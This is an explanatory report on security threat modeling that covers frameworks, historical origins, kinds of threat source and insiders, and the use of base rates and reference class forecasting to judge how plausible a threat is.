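# Threat modeling: working out the likely sources of harm before choosing defences

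## What threat modeling is and where it came from

Threat modeling is a structured way of asking who or what could harm something, how, and how plausible each threat is, before spending money or effort on protection. It is a computer security term, and engineers apply the method to software design, but soldiers, intelligence agencies and private individuals reason in much the same way.

*Your Security Plan*, a guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, gives the example of someone who keeps a passport, jewellery and financial papers in a shared house. It lists burglars, roommates and guests as people the owner might worry about. If burglars are the likely threat, the owner should spend money on the front door, and perhaps on an alarm if the neighbourhood has a history of break-ins. If a roommate is the likely threat, a better front-door lock won't help, because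 the roommate has a key. A small safe in the bedroom would do more. The right defence depends on who is likely to cause the harm, even when the house and the valuables are the same. Where break-ins are rare and the roommates are trustworthy, an ordinary lock may be enough.

### Terms

Six terms recur throughout the subject.

| Term | Meaning | In the shared house |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A way in which harm could come about, made up of a source, a route and an effect | A burglar climbs through the kitchen window and takes the passport |
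| Threat source | The person, group, system, accident or natural event from which the harm would come | The burglar, or a faulty heater |
| Adversary | A threat source that acts on purpose and can change its plans | The burglar, but not the heater |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that a threat source could use or trigger | A window that does not lock |
| Defence | Any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe; security texts often call it a control | A window lock, a smoke alarm, copies of the papers |
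| Risk | How likely a harm is, taken together with how bad it would be | A fire is less likely than a petty theft and far worse |

These definitions closely follow the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, whether or not anyone intends it. It sorts the sources of threats into hostile attacks, human errors, failures of an organisation's own equipment, and disasters or failures beyond its control. The same event can have different sources. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Stricter background checks on staff would help only against the malicious administrator.

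Security writers are less consistent than the table suggests. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Adam Shostack observed that people in the field use "threat" both for the person attacking a system and for what might go wrong. *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from Shostack + Associates, acknowledges that both uses persist. This causes trouble because a list of actors differs from a list of threats. "Burglars" belongs on the first list and becomes a threat only when someone adds how they would get in and what they would take.

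"Risk" has a similar problem. EFF uses it for likelihood alone, so the risk of a building collapsing is much greater in San Francisco, where earthquakes are common, than in Stockholm. NIST combines likelihood with the size of the harm. This combined sense is more useful for deciding what to protect, because ranking by likelihood alone would put a stolen doormat above a house fire.

The phrase "threat model" has two uses. When one security engineer asks another "What's your threat model?", they want to know whom or what the other is worried about. Shostack (2014), in *Helpful Tools*, gives typical answers, such as the user's own internet provider or someone with physical access to the machine. The phrase can also mean a written analysis of a particular design, as in "Can I see your threat model?"

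### The four questions

Shostack ran threat modeling within Microsoft's software development process and later founded a consultancy. The framework most closely associated with him consists of four questions:

1. What are we working on? The team describes the system, often with a diagram.
2. What can go wrong? The team lists the threats to that system.
3. What are we going to do about it? The team chooses a response to each threat.
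4. Did we do a good job? The team checks its own analysis and the responses it chose.

Shostack worked on the four questions between 2006 and 2014, and *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) defends their exact wording. Early versions asked what "you" are working on, as an outside consultant would; "we" includes the people doing the work. "Working on" is better than "building" because it limits the analysis to the current part of the project, where changes are still easy to make. "What can go wrong?" lets a team avoid arguing over what counts as a threat. The third question avoids the word "fix" because a team may also accept a risk, pass it to someone else or drop the feature. For example, a company that collects photographs of identity documents at sign-up and never looks at them again can stop collecting them. The fourth question began as a mechanical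 check (is there a diagram, did anyone find any threats?) and grew to cover whether the work was effective and worth the time.

The same questions appear in *Threat Modeling Manifesto* (Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and colleagues, 2020), a joint statement by fifteen practitioners and academics. It defines threat modeling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The manifesto changes the last question to "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack considers this wording helpful for beginners but harder to use over the long run, since nobody can easily say what "good enough" is.

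A team can answer all four questions, and satisfy the 2020 definition, without naming an adversary. EFF's list of six questions for individuals starts with what to protect, followed by "Who do I want to protect it from?" EFF's glossary entry *Threat model* explains that nobody can protect against every kind of trick or adversary, so people should concentrate on who might want their data, what they might want from it and how they might get it.

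### Three places to start

In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* (2008), Shostack uses the example of a house to explain the choice of where to start. One analyst can start from the structure, noting a wall, a picture window and a tree beside it that anyone could climb. For software, this means diagramming the programs, the stored data and the flows between them, then asking what could go wrong with each element. Another analyst starts from the assets, listing the jewellery and photographs (or the database of credit card numbers) and asking how someone might get at them. A third starts from the attacker, asking who might want these things, what they are capable of and how they would go about it.

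Much software practice starts from the system, and Shostack's two papers of 2008 give reasons for this from experience at Microsoft. Everyone in software can draw a diagram on a whiteboard, but far fewer can "think like an attacker". Shostack found that this advice meant nothing to many engineers, who were reluctant to admit it. He suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to understand the difficulty. A firm that sells the same package to thousands of customers also cannot easily estimate the attackers' motives or resources, because different customers have different enemies.

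Starting from assets is more disputed. Shostack (2014), in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, uses the example of a retail bank, where the asset is money and money moves only through one central system, the general ledger. But almost everything the bank runs, from its website to its tax calculators, has some access to the ledger, so listing every place where money could move produces a model of the software. It also takes more work than modeling the software directly, because it requires people who can explain the business. Gunnar Peterson, a reviewer of Shostack's book, disagreed, arguing that in banks and healthcare companies, talking about accounts and confidential data involves more of the organisation and makes it easier to connect a threat to a business loss. Shostack agreed about the connection to losses, but concluded that people who know the software should start with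 the software.

Shostack's arguments are strongest for the engineers he had in mind, who are looking for flaws in a product they are building. They are less convincing when the decision is what to protect. A city choosing which of its railway stations to guard learns little from a diagram of each one, since every station has entrances, crowds and unattended bags. The stations differ mainly in who might attack them and which one those people would pick. Shostack acknowledges that starting from the attacker "works great" against a foreign army with a known doctrine, physical limits and weapons that take years to develop, and less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers. Its usefulness depends on what the defender knows about the attacker. NIST points out that knowing an adversary's intent and choice of targets narrows the set of events worth considering.

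The rest of this report mostly starts from plausible sources of harm, including accidents, because it deals with decisions about where to put limited protection. The drawback is that no threats will be listed under a source nobody thought of. NIST treats all three orientations as covering the same factors in a different order, but warns that the choice can bias the result and leave some risks unidentified, so it recommends a second pass from another direction. Braiterman and colleagues list exaggerated attention to adversaries, assets or techniques among the habits that spoil threat modeling.

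### History

The method has military and government origins as well as commercial ones. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), a paper for the research organisation RAND, Ware asked whether a foreign intelligence service might have reason to concentrate on a computer network. A companion paper, *System Implications of Information Privacy* (Petersen and Turn, 1967), covers countermeasures for shared computers, including encryption, one-time passwords and personnel checks.

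A full procedure came out of the Vietnam War. The US commander in the Pacific set up a small team, code-named PURPLE DRAGON, to find out how the enemy was learning of certain combat operations in advance. According to *The National OPSEC Program* (Interagency OPSEC Support Staff, 1990), ordinary security measures were in place but did little to protect unclassified details that enemy intelligence could piece together. The team therefore examined American operations from the enemy's viewpoint. It worked out which information mattered, what the enemy could collect, where the operations revealed it and how likely the enemy was to exploit it, and only then proposed remedies. The team called this "operations security", or OPSEC. A presidential directive later set out five steps in order: identify the critical information, analyse the threats, analyse the vulnerabilities, assess the risks, and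 apply countermeasures. Here "threat" means an adversary's ability to gather and use information, which is yet another sense of the word. *Joint Publication 3-13.3*, a statement of US military doctrine, quotes Frederick the Great's 1747 instructions to his generals, "If you try to hold everything, you hold nothing", and lists the same five steps.

The attack tree, computer security's best-known diagram, is based on the fault trees that safety engineers were already using to trace a failure back to its possible causes. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) reports that Weiss adapted the idea to deliberate attacks in 1991, with a tree of ways to gain administrator rights on a UNIX computer. Edward Amoroso's 1994 textbook called such diagrams threat trees, and a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues introduced the term "attack tree". *Attack Tree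 Origins*, a page by Amenaza Technologies, which sells attack-tree software, reports that Amoroso first met such trees on a project with colleagues from defence and intelligence, and that a working group sponsored by the National Security Agency did the research behind the 1998 paper.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote that paper, brought the trees to a wide audience. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) argued that "security" means little until one can answer the question "Secure from whom?" The tree sets out the possible attacks, and defenders use what they know about the attacker to decide which branches deserve attention. Someone worried about organised crime has to consider expensive attacks and people willing to go to jail, but can usually leave out bribery and blackmail if the likely attackers are bored graduate students.

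In the same year, Microsoft took the other approach, which was to start from the system. On 1 April 1999 two employees, Kohnfelder and Garg, circulated an internal memo, *The threats to our products*, in which they urged every product team to look for threats in its product's design using STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. The memo stayed out of public view for more than a decade, but in *20 Years of STRIDE* Shostack calls it revolutionary, as the first work to structure the process of finding threats. Weiss and Amoroso had published structured diagrams years earlier, so the claim holds only in a narrow sense. STRIDE was meant to help people think of attacks they would otherwise have missed, whereas a tree organises attacks that somebody has already thought of.

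By 2008 Microsoft had used the method for nearly a decade, and Shostack wrote frankly about its difficulties. Some versions had grown to nine or eleven steps, though most people using them had probably had at most two hours of training in the previous few years. His own version had four steps: draw the system, list the threats, deal with them, and verify the work. When a reviewer asked for evidence that these approaches were the right ones, he replied that he claimed only that they were useful. The questions in their modern form appeared in his 2014 book, and the joint statement followed in 2020. There is still no single agreed method. Kordy and colleagues had counted more than thirty tree-like approaches by 2013, and when the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed twelve threat modeling methods, it recommended none over the others.

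### The order of the work

A defender who starts from the source of harm follows roughly the same steps as in operations security, but gives more attention to evidence and to what happens after the defences are in place. The second step is especially hard for advanced AI because there have been few past incidents.

1. List the people, groups, systems, accidents and natural events that could cause the harm.
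2. Use past incidents to judge which of them are plausible.
3. Trace how each plausible source could get from where it is now to the harm.
4. Rank the resulting threats and choose defences against the ones that matter most.
5. Work out how an adversary would respond to those defences.
6. Where nobody knows what the adversary wants, consider defences that do not depend on knowing it.
7. Check whether the threat model was any good, and revise it.

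## Listing who or what could cause harm

NIST's four kinds of threat source are a good place to start the list, because only one of them involves an enemy. An analyst can go through the examples of each kind and check which apply.

| Kind of source | Examples | What to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Outsiders, insiders, competitors, suppliers, customers, states | Who they are, what they want and what they can do |
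| Accidental | A user or administrator who makes a mistake in everyday work | How much of the system the mistake would affect |
| Structural | Ageing disks, failed cooling, software that runs out of resources | How much of the system would fail |
| Environmental | Fires, floods, earthquakes, loss of outside power or telephone lines | How much of the system would fail |

Harm can come from animals and accidents as well as from deliberate attackers. In March 2012, the power failed at one of Google's data centres in Belgium, and some of the data stored there became corrupted. Investigators found that a cat had damaged a power supply outside the building, setting off a chain of failures inside. Adkins, Huska and Barnason tell this story alongside one about a spy in *Understanding Adversaries*, a chapter of a Google book on secure and reliable systems. They also mention fishing boats that accidentally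 cut undersea cables.

A list of only attackers would have left out the cat. Accidents that have the same effect can share an entry, so "loss of outside power" would cover cats, storms and careless builders, and backup power helps against all of them. Adversaries usually need separate entries, because what they want affects what they will attack. *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats*, from the US defence information centre CSIAC, adds political and economic sources, which might include a new law or a supplier's bankruptcy.

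### What to record about an adversary

The analyst should record each adversary's capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is skill, money and staff. Intent is what the adversary wants and how much it minds getting caught. Opportunity is access to the target, such as a key, a password or a job in the building. In the shared house, a dishonest roommate may have little skill but has plenty of opportunity, while a professional burglar has the skill but still needs a way in.

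NIST counts opportunity as part of capability, and rates "targeting" as its third characteristic. The targeting scale runs from adversaries who may not be aiming at anyone in particular to those who persistently study one organisation, down to particular employees and suppliers. Opportunity is still worth recording separately because it is often the easiest of the three for a defender to change. For example, a householder can take back a roommate's key but can't make a burglar less skilled.

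The NIST scale for intent combines the adversary's goal with how much it cares about being detected. An adversary at the bottom wants to deface or disrupt something and doesn't care who notices. One near the top wants to stay inside an organisation's systems so that it can do serious damage later, and takes great care to remain hidden. This matters when choosing defences because better monitoring hinders an adversary that needs to stay hidden much more than one that doesn't.

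NIST does not expect adversaries to attempt attacks that they know are beyond them, attacks that they expect to fail, or attacks on organisations they aren't targeting. The last assumption can be misleading, because a small firm can lose its files to a criminal who has never heard of it but sends the same malicious email to thousands of addresses.

### Motives and profiles

Adkins and colleagues list eight motives for attacking a computer system: fun, fame, activism, financial gain, coercion, manipulation, espionage and destruction. They also describe the people likely to have them. Hobbyists mostly want to understand how things work, and professional vulnerability researchers look for flaws in order to report them, so both can be useful to a defender. Governments, activists, criminals and insiders are more often a concern. Adkins and colleagues also discuss automated attacks. AI systems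 themselves are now a possible source of harm too.

An attacker's motive affects the likely target. Suppose activists and an intelligence agency both take an interest in the same messaging company. The activists want the public to notice, so they are likely to attack what the public sees. In 2015 the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Bashar al-Assad, took over a service that delivered the US Army's website and showed visitors a pro-Assad message. In November 2012 the group Anonymous knocked many Israeli websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Against such attackers, Adkins and colleagues recommend up-to-date software, the capacity to withstand floods of traffic, and backups that can restore a site quickly.

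An intelligence agency wants to get the private messages, or something that will lead to them, without being noticed, and it may attack a supplier to do so. In 2011 attackers whom many experts link to Chinese intelligence broke into RSA, a security company, and stole the secret values behind its login tokens. These let them generate valid login codes for Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor. Quick backups would not have helped, because the attackers were copying information rather than destroying it. A company with such an adversary should first protect its most sensitive data, then keep adding layers of defence. Adkins and colleagues accept that a government may have far more to spend than the defender. They hope to make the attack expensive enough, and the risk of discovery high enough, that the attackers expose themselves.

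Criminals usually want money, but they may steal information to get it. Three criminals in China made a few million dollars in 2014 and 2015 by stealing information about planned mergers from law firms and using it to trade shares. A law firm that asked only who might steal its own money would have missed them.

The profiles overlap. In 2018 the US Justice Department indicted Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean accused of taking part in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which demanded money, and in an attack on Sony Pictures meant to stop the release of a film. Attackers can also disguise their motives. The NotPetya malware of 2017 looked like ransomware, but some researchers believe a Russian state-sponsored group built it to hit Ukraine. Adkins and colleagues therefore advise defenders to concentrate on how attackers work before worrying about exactly who they are. That is good advice for investigating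 an attack, but a defender deciding what to protect also needs some idea of what an attacker might want, even without knowing the attacker's name.

### People who did not expect to be targets

Google's *A new approach to China* (January 2010) announced that attackers operating from China had broken into the company's systems and stolen intellectual property. Google believed that a main goal was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers seem to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date an account was created, but no messages. The campaign, which researchers named Operation Aurora, also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in fields including finance, media and chemicals. According to Adkins and colleagues, many of the victims had not considered themselves at risk of attack by a state.

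According to the American Public Power Association, Nick Lawler of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, took a call in November 2023 from someone who said he was from the FBI and that Chinese hackers were in the utility's network. Lawler thought it was a scam. He still had doubts after checking with the local FBI office, because Littleton generates no electricity and isn't part of the bulk power system. The caller was genuine, and Littleton was one of about 200 victims of a group known as Volt Typhoon. Miller (2025), in *Patrick Miller Testimony*, told a US government commission that the intruders had gone undetected for more than 300 days and had collected data that could help with later, disruptive attacks.

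Lawler's reasoning was sensible but incomplete. He considered how important Littleton was, but the attackers may have wanted it for practice, for information or as one part of something larger. Attackers can also use one organisation against others. In 2012, attackers broke into the software company Adobe so that they could sign their malware with its official certificate and get it past antivirus programs. To identify threats like this, someone making a list should ask what an outsider could do with each thing the organisation holds, as well as how losing it would harm the owner.

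The exercise app Strava published a world map of its users' activity, built from 13 trillion location points that few people would have thought dangerous. Fortune (2018) reported that Nathan Ruser, an Australian analyst, noticed that US bases in war zones stood out clearly on the map. In North American and European cities, the tracks of many joggers ran together, but in places such as rural Syria, almost nobody except soldiers and aid workers wore a fitness tracker. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) points out that even a single soldier's patrol path could show up. Satellite pictures already showed most of the sites, so the map revealed more about how people moved around the bases than about the bases' locations.

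A threat model for the app might have listed password thieves but not foreign armies, while planners at the base might have thought of foreign armies and overlooked the soldiers' watches. By 2026, military officials had received reports that adversaries had used commercially available location data to target US forces in war zones (Satter, 2026, *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*).

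### Insiders

The soldiers with fitness trackers were insiders, though they meant no harm. Security writers disagree about who counts as an insider. Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2010), in *A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"*, compare five definitions. Depending on the definition, an insider must have permission to use a system, fully control part of it, or only know confidential facts. They conclude that being an insider depends on access, which comes in degrees. Knowledge and trust matter because knowledge helps people gain access and organisations give access to people they trust.

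Insiders are hard to stop because the rules in a computer are cruder than the rules people have in mind. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a hospital wants Mary to read patient records only to compile statistics. The computer can't check why she is reading them, so its actual rule is that the account "mary" may read the records. If Mary, or anyone else who got into her account, read the records in order to sell them, the computer would allow it.

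The same authors suggest ranking people by what they can access. Suppose a company has four system administrators. All four can use the printers and desktop computers, but only the two senior ones can open the chief executive's email, so those two go at the top of the list of people who might steal it. Anyone who could use their accounts belongs there too, such as a relative at an unlocked home computer or the shop that repairs it.

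Judging people by personality is less reliable. Much of the research consists of interviews with convicted spies and saboteurs, and as of 2010 Bishop and colleagues knew of no study that had compared them with employees in general. When human resources experts rated combinations of twelve warning signs, including disgruntlement and disregard for authority, they only partly agreed. A report of a meeting at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also says that outward traits may be a poor guide, because insiders can be incompetent, unwitting, coerced or vengeful. It recommends choosing defences according to a person's access, intent and technical ability.

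A malicious insider has a plan and usually hopes to avoid the consequences. One man, dismissed for poor performance, deleted 23 of his former employer's servers, which cost the company important contracts. Cutting off access promptly when someone leaves would help against this, as would backups that the person can't reach. For current employees, Adkins and colleagues recommend giving each person only the access the job requires and reviewing records of who opened what. The reviews may also deter theft, since most employees who steal want to keep their jobs.

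Careless people can cause harm without a plan that anyone could discover, and rules alone may not help much. Jalopnik's *Naval Officer Leaks Aircraft Carrier Location On Strava With Deck Runs* describes how a French officer gave away the position of the carrier Charles de Gaulle in 2026 by posting a run around its deck. The French armed forces already had guidelines against this. The Pentagon banned location tracking on personal devices in conflict zones in 2018, yet Fakti.bg's *Fitness app Strava reveals secret US bases*, which summarises a Sky News investigation, reports that more than 1,300 US soldiers and contractors in the Middle East were publicly sharing their workouts. The investigators infer from places and dates that some of the routes are connected to later Iranian missile strikes, including one that killed three soldiers in Jordan, but Iran may have had other information. It would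 be safer to make such mistakes impossible, for instance by keeping the devices off the base, or to make them easy to undo. Similarly, if an accountant is too tired to notice a misplaced decimal point, a colleague who checks the figures can catch it.

Coercion calls for a different defence. Adkins and colleagues imagine a stranger who threatens an engineer's family to get the encryption keys for a website. The engineer may be honest, careful and well trained, and the fear of losing a job is unlikely to outweigh the threat. If the system requires two people to approve any release of the keys, the engineer can't hand them over alone, and the stranger has less reason to make the threat. A confidential way to ask for help would also help. Requiring two people also protects against a malicious employee, unless the second person is working with the first.

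### Which sources to keep

A useful list includes only plausible sources of harm, since almost any source is imaginable. A source is plausible if there is some evidence that it has a reason to cause the harm, the ability to do so and a way to reach the target. An accident or natural event is plausible if the conditions for it exist, such as a flood where a building stands on a flood plain.

NIST offers a scale for rating the evidence for particular kinds of attack or accident. An event is "confirmed" if the organisation has seen it, "expected" if its peers or partners have, "anticipated" if a trusted source has reported it, "predicted" if a trusted source has forecast it, and "possible" if a somewhat credible source has described it. Each organisation decides how much evidence it needs before considering an event, and a cautious one will need less. Google's announcement in 2010 would have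 raised the threat of attack by a state to "expected" for a chemical company that had never seen one, because other chemical companies were among the targets.

The fact that an attack has happened to somebody isn't always enough reason to list it. The US National Security Agency once intercepted shipments of Cisco network equipment and put backdoors in them. Adkins and colleagues use the case to warn against underestimating a well-funded adversary, but they call such cases very much the exception and advise most organisations to deal with stolen passwords first. A local bakery can leave the interception of its router off the list unless it has reason to think an intelligence agency is interested in it. Past incidents are the best guide to how often each kind of attack happens.

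The analyst should keep a record of what was left off. The NIST templates include a column for whether each source is in scope, and NIST suggests moving events that seem unable to do harm to a separate table, so that later assessments can return to them. It helps to add the reason for leaving a source out and what would bring it back. A small company with a fitness app for amateur cyclists in one city might write:

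| Source left off | Reason | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence agencies | The users are civilians who ride in one city | Soldiers or officials start using the app, or an agency takes data from a similar company |
| Political activists | The app has no public posts and the company avoids politics | The company adds a forum or takes on a controversial sponsor |
| Outside programmers | Only employees write the code or see the data | The company accepts code from volunteers or shares data with other apps |

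Somebody has to be responsible for noticing these changes. The sales staff may be the first to learn that an army unit has signed up, so they need to know that it matters.

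## Using past incidents to judge which threats are plausible

Every source left on the list could cause harm, but some might do so every month and others once in several centuries. The simplest way to distinguish them is to check how often similar harm has come to similar people or organisations. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to help estimate how likely the harm is. A base rate is how often an event happens in that class, per case or per year. If burglars broke into 2 of every 100 houses in a neighbourhood last year, the base rate is 2% a year. That is a reasonable first estimate for the shared house, before considering details such as the kitchen window.

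### The outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he put together in the 1970s to write a textbook for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long other teams had needed from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40% of them had never finished, and he couldn't think of one that had taken less than seven years. Fox rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took another eight years, and nobody ever used it.

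Fox already knew about the other teams when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate, but he hadn't thought to use their results. He had taken what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the inside view: he worked from the plan in hand and imagined how it would go. The outside view starts from what happened in similar cases. Kahneman considers the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, but he has a more general argument for the outside view. A large project can go wrong in many ways, most of them too unlikely to foresee one by one, and the history of other projects already includes their effects. Similarly, a firm that imagines how someone might break in will consider only the methods it can think of, while records of attacks on similar firms include methods that surprised the victims.

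Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) described a way to correct this, called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the spread of their outcomes, and decides where the new project falls in that spread.

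The British government adopted the procedure for large transport projects in 2004. For roads, the reference class was 172 completed projects, 80% of which had exceeded their budgets by no more than 32%. A planner who expects a motorway to cost £100 million, and wants an 80% chance of staying within budget, should therefore ask for £132 million. Rail projects had a worse record. When the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed a planned tram line in Edinburgh, the promoters had estimated £255 million and added 25% for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. Judging by earlier rail projects, they needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

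The last step is to adjust for whatever is special about the case. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes this as judging whether the project is more or less risky than others in its class. Flyvbjerg would let planners use a smaller allowance only with evidence that they estimated costs significantly better than their predecessors. People tend to adjust too much, so Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, recommend making an intuitive estimate and then moving it back towards the average of the class. In the shared house, a window that doesn't lock is a good reason to go above 2%, but a general feeling that the street is quiet is weak grounds for going below it.

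### Evidence that it improves forecasts

The best experimental evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, then asked them questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The training took less than an hour and covered comparison classes, base rates and other techniques, such as averaging several estimates. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower scores are better. Training improved the average score by 6% to 12%, depending on the year. In the second year, the trained group averaged 0.34 and the others 0.39.

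The experiment tested the whole course, so it doesn't isolate how much reference classes contributed to the gain. In the final year, trained forecasters could tick which of ten principles they had used, and the forecasts that used reference classes were the most accurate. However, the forecasters chose when to use them, and may have chosen questions where good comparisons were easy to find.

Evidence from construction is more dramatic but harder to interpret. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that average cost overruns in Britain fell from 38% before the government required reference class forecasting to 5% afterwards. The earlier figure came from 50 large public projects and the later one from 39 transport projects, so the two groups differed in more than the forecasting method. Bigger budgets also reduce overruns even if construction costs stay the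 same, and Park notes that planners are more likely to spend available money.

Park's comparison with the United States partly addresses this problem. American planners, who did not use the method, set budgets meant to be sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of their projects stayed within budget. British planners aimed for 50%, and 62% of their projects stayed within budget, though individual projects still ranged from 58% under to 176% over. The method made budgets about right on average but did not show which projects would go badly wrong. Similarly, a base rate for burglary can be accurate for a street without showing which house will be burgled next.

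Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, also found that reference class forecasting beat the most common traditional methods at forecasting both cost and time, using data from real projects. None of these studies tested forecasts of crime or hacking. The case for using the outside view there is that the task is similar and that people in security have their own incentives to misjudge danger. A manager who wants to launch a product may play down the danger, and a security team that wants a larger budget may exaggerate it.

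Flyvbjerg thinks the method is less likely to help where people distort forecasts on purpose, because they don't want accurate ones. Kahneman told Park that it should still help if an independent body does the check. A firm can follow this advice by having someone with no stake in the decision choose the reference class, since someone with a stake could pick one that gives the answer they want.

### Choosing the reference class

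That choice matters because every case belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that versions of it arise under all the main interpretations of probability, not just the frequency interpretation, as many philosophers had thought. These include the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, so an analyst can't escape the problem by calling the estimate a judgment.

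Suppose a small law firm that handles mergers wants to know how likely it is that someone will steal its clients' files. It might find figures like these, which are invented:

| Reference class | Thefts | Firm-years observed | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small businesses | 200 | 10,000 | 2% a year |
| Law firms | 25 | 500 | 5% a year |
| Law firms that handle mergers | 3 | 30 | 10% a year |

A firm-year is one firm observed for one year. All three rates are correct, and the firm belongs to all three classes. The last class resembles the firm most but contains only three thefts, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 29% a year.

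Flyvbjerg's rule is that a reference class must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, tried to find this balance using 52 real projects. They defined the classes by between one and six properties, such as industry and project size. The method improved time forecasts by 2.2 percentage points with one property and by 6.9 with five. Adding a sixth reduced the gain to 6.6 points, and cost forecasts followed the same pattern. These results are preliminary, and the best number of properties will depend on how many cases are available, since an analyst with thousands of cases can define classes more narrowly.

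A property belongs in the definition of a class only if there is reason to think that the rate changes with it. Handling mergers qualifies, because thieves have broken into law firms to steal information they could use to trade shares. Choosing the classes before looking at their rates also helps prevent people from rejecting a class because its rate is unwelcome.

The law firm should then report the range, here 2% to 10% a year, along with the class it considers most relevant and why. If a defence is worth buying even at 2%, the firm doesn't need to settle which class is right. If it is worth buying only above 5%, the firm has a reason to look for better data on similar firms.

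Organisations that make many predictions can use the outcomes to improve them. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish estimating one individual probability from estimating many at once. If an insurer with thousands of customers has two models that disagree about a group of them, it can wait a year, count the claims from that group, and correct whichever model was further off. The law firm will see only whether it had a theft that year, and it can learn very little from that.

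### Combining the base rate with one's own record

The firm's own history is still evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how much weight to give it. Suppose the reference class suggests 3 incidents in 100 firm-years, or 3% a year, and the firm has had 1 incident in the past 5 years. Its own record taken alone would give 1/5, or 20% a year. The combined estimate adds the incidents together and divides by the total number of years:

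(3 + 1) / (100 + 5) = 4/105, or about 3.8% a year.

This is the standard Bayesian result if incidents happen independently at a steady rate and the earlier belief is expressed as a gamma distribution, a mathematically convenient choice. The incident raises the estimate by about a quarter but leaves it far below 20%, because five years is a short time and one incident could easily be bad luck. At a steady 3.8% a year, the firm would have about a one in three chance of at least one incident over the next ten years.

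The 100 firm-years represent how much the analyst trusts the class as a guide to this firm, so they need not match the number in the data. A survey might cover 50,000 firm-years at businesses so varied that their average is a weak guide to any one of them. The analyst could then keep the 3% rate but count it as only 10 firm-years, or 0.3 incidents. The updated rate would be (0.3 + 1) / (10 + 5), or about 8.7% a year. Anyone who reports an updated rate should therefore say how many firm-years they counted the class as.

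A firm that has had no incidents in 20 years has an observed rate of zero, but the true rate could be much higher. If incidents arrive independently at a rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is *e*<sup>−20*r*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when 20*r* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/20, or 0.15 incidents a year. In general, the bound after *n* years without an incident is about 3/*n*.

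The best estimate is lower than the upper bound. Adding the firm's 20 quiet years to the earlier reference class, which had 3 incidents in 100 firm-years, gives 3 incidents in 120 firm-years, or 2.5% a year. Without the reference class, the quiet years would prove little, as the upper bound shows. To show from its own clean record alone that the rate is below 1% a year, the firm would need about 300 years without an incident. The same evidence could come from 300 similar firms in one year without an incident.

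Both calculations assume that the firm would have noticed an incident. The Littleton utility would have counted no incidents until the FBI called. The calculations also assume that the next year will resemble the past 20. A firm that moved its files online three years ago has only three relevant years of records, which puts the upper bound at about 100%.

### Reading a breach report

Most organisations have too few incidents of their own to learn much from them, so they turn to published collections. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is one of the largest. Verizon, a telecommunications company, gathers cases from police forces, investigators, insurers and others. This edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents in which someone unauthorised is confirmed to have obtained data.

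Attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. The share that began with stolen credentials, such as passwords, fell from 22% to 13%. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this was the first time in the report's 19-year history that credentials were not the most common way in. A firm that had focused mostly on passwords would have good reason to check how quickly it fixes vulnerabilities.

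The data shows a real change, but it is smaller than it looks. This year, Verizon began counting pretexting, where the attacker invents a story to talk the victim into helping, often by phone, as a separate first step. Some of these cases would previously have counted as stolen credentials. Under the old categories, credentials would have been at 16%, so relabelling accounts for a third of their fall. The percentages also leave out breaches caused by employees' errors or misuse of their access, so they are a poor guide to the risk from a careless accountant.

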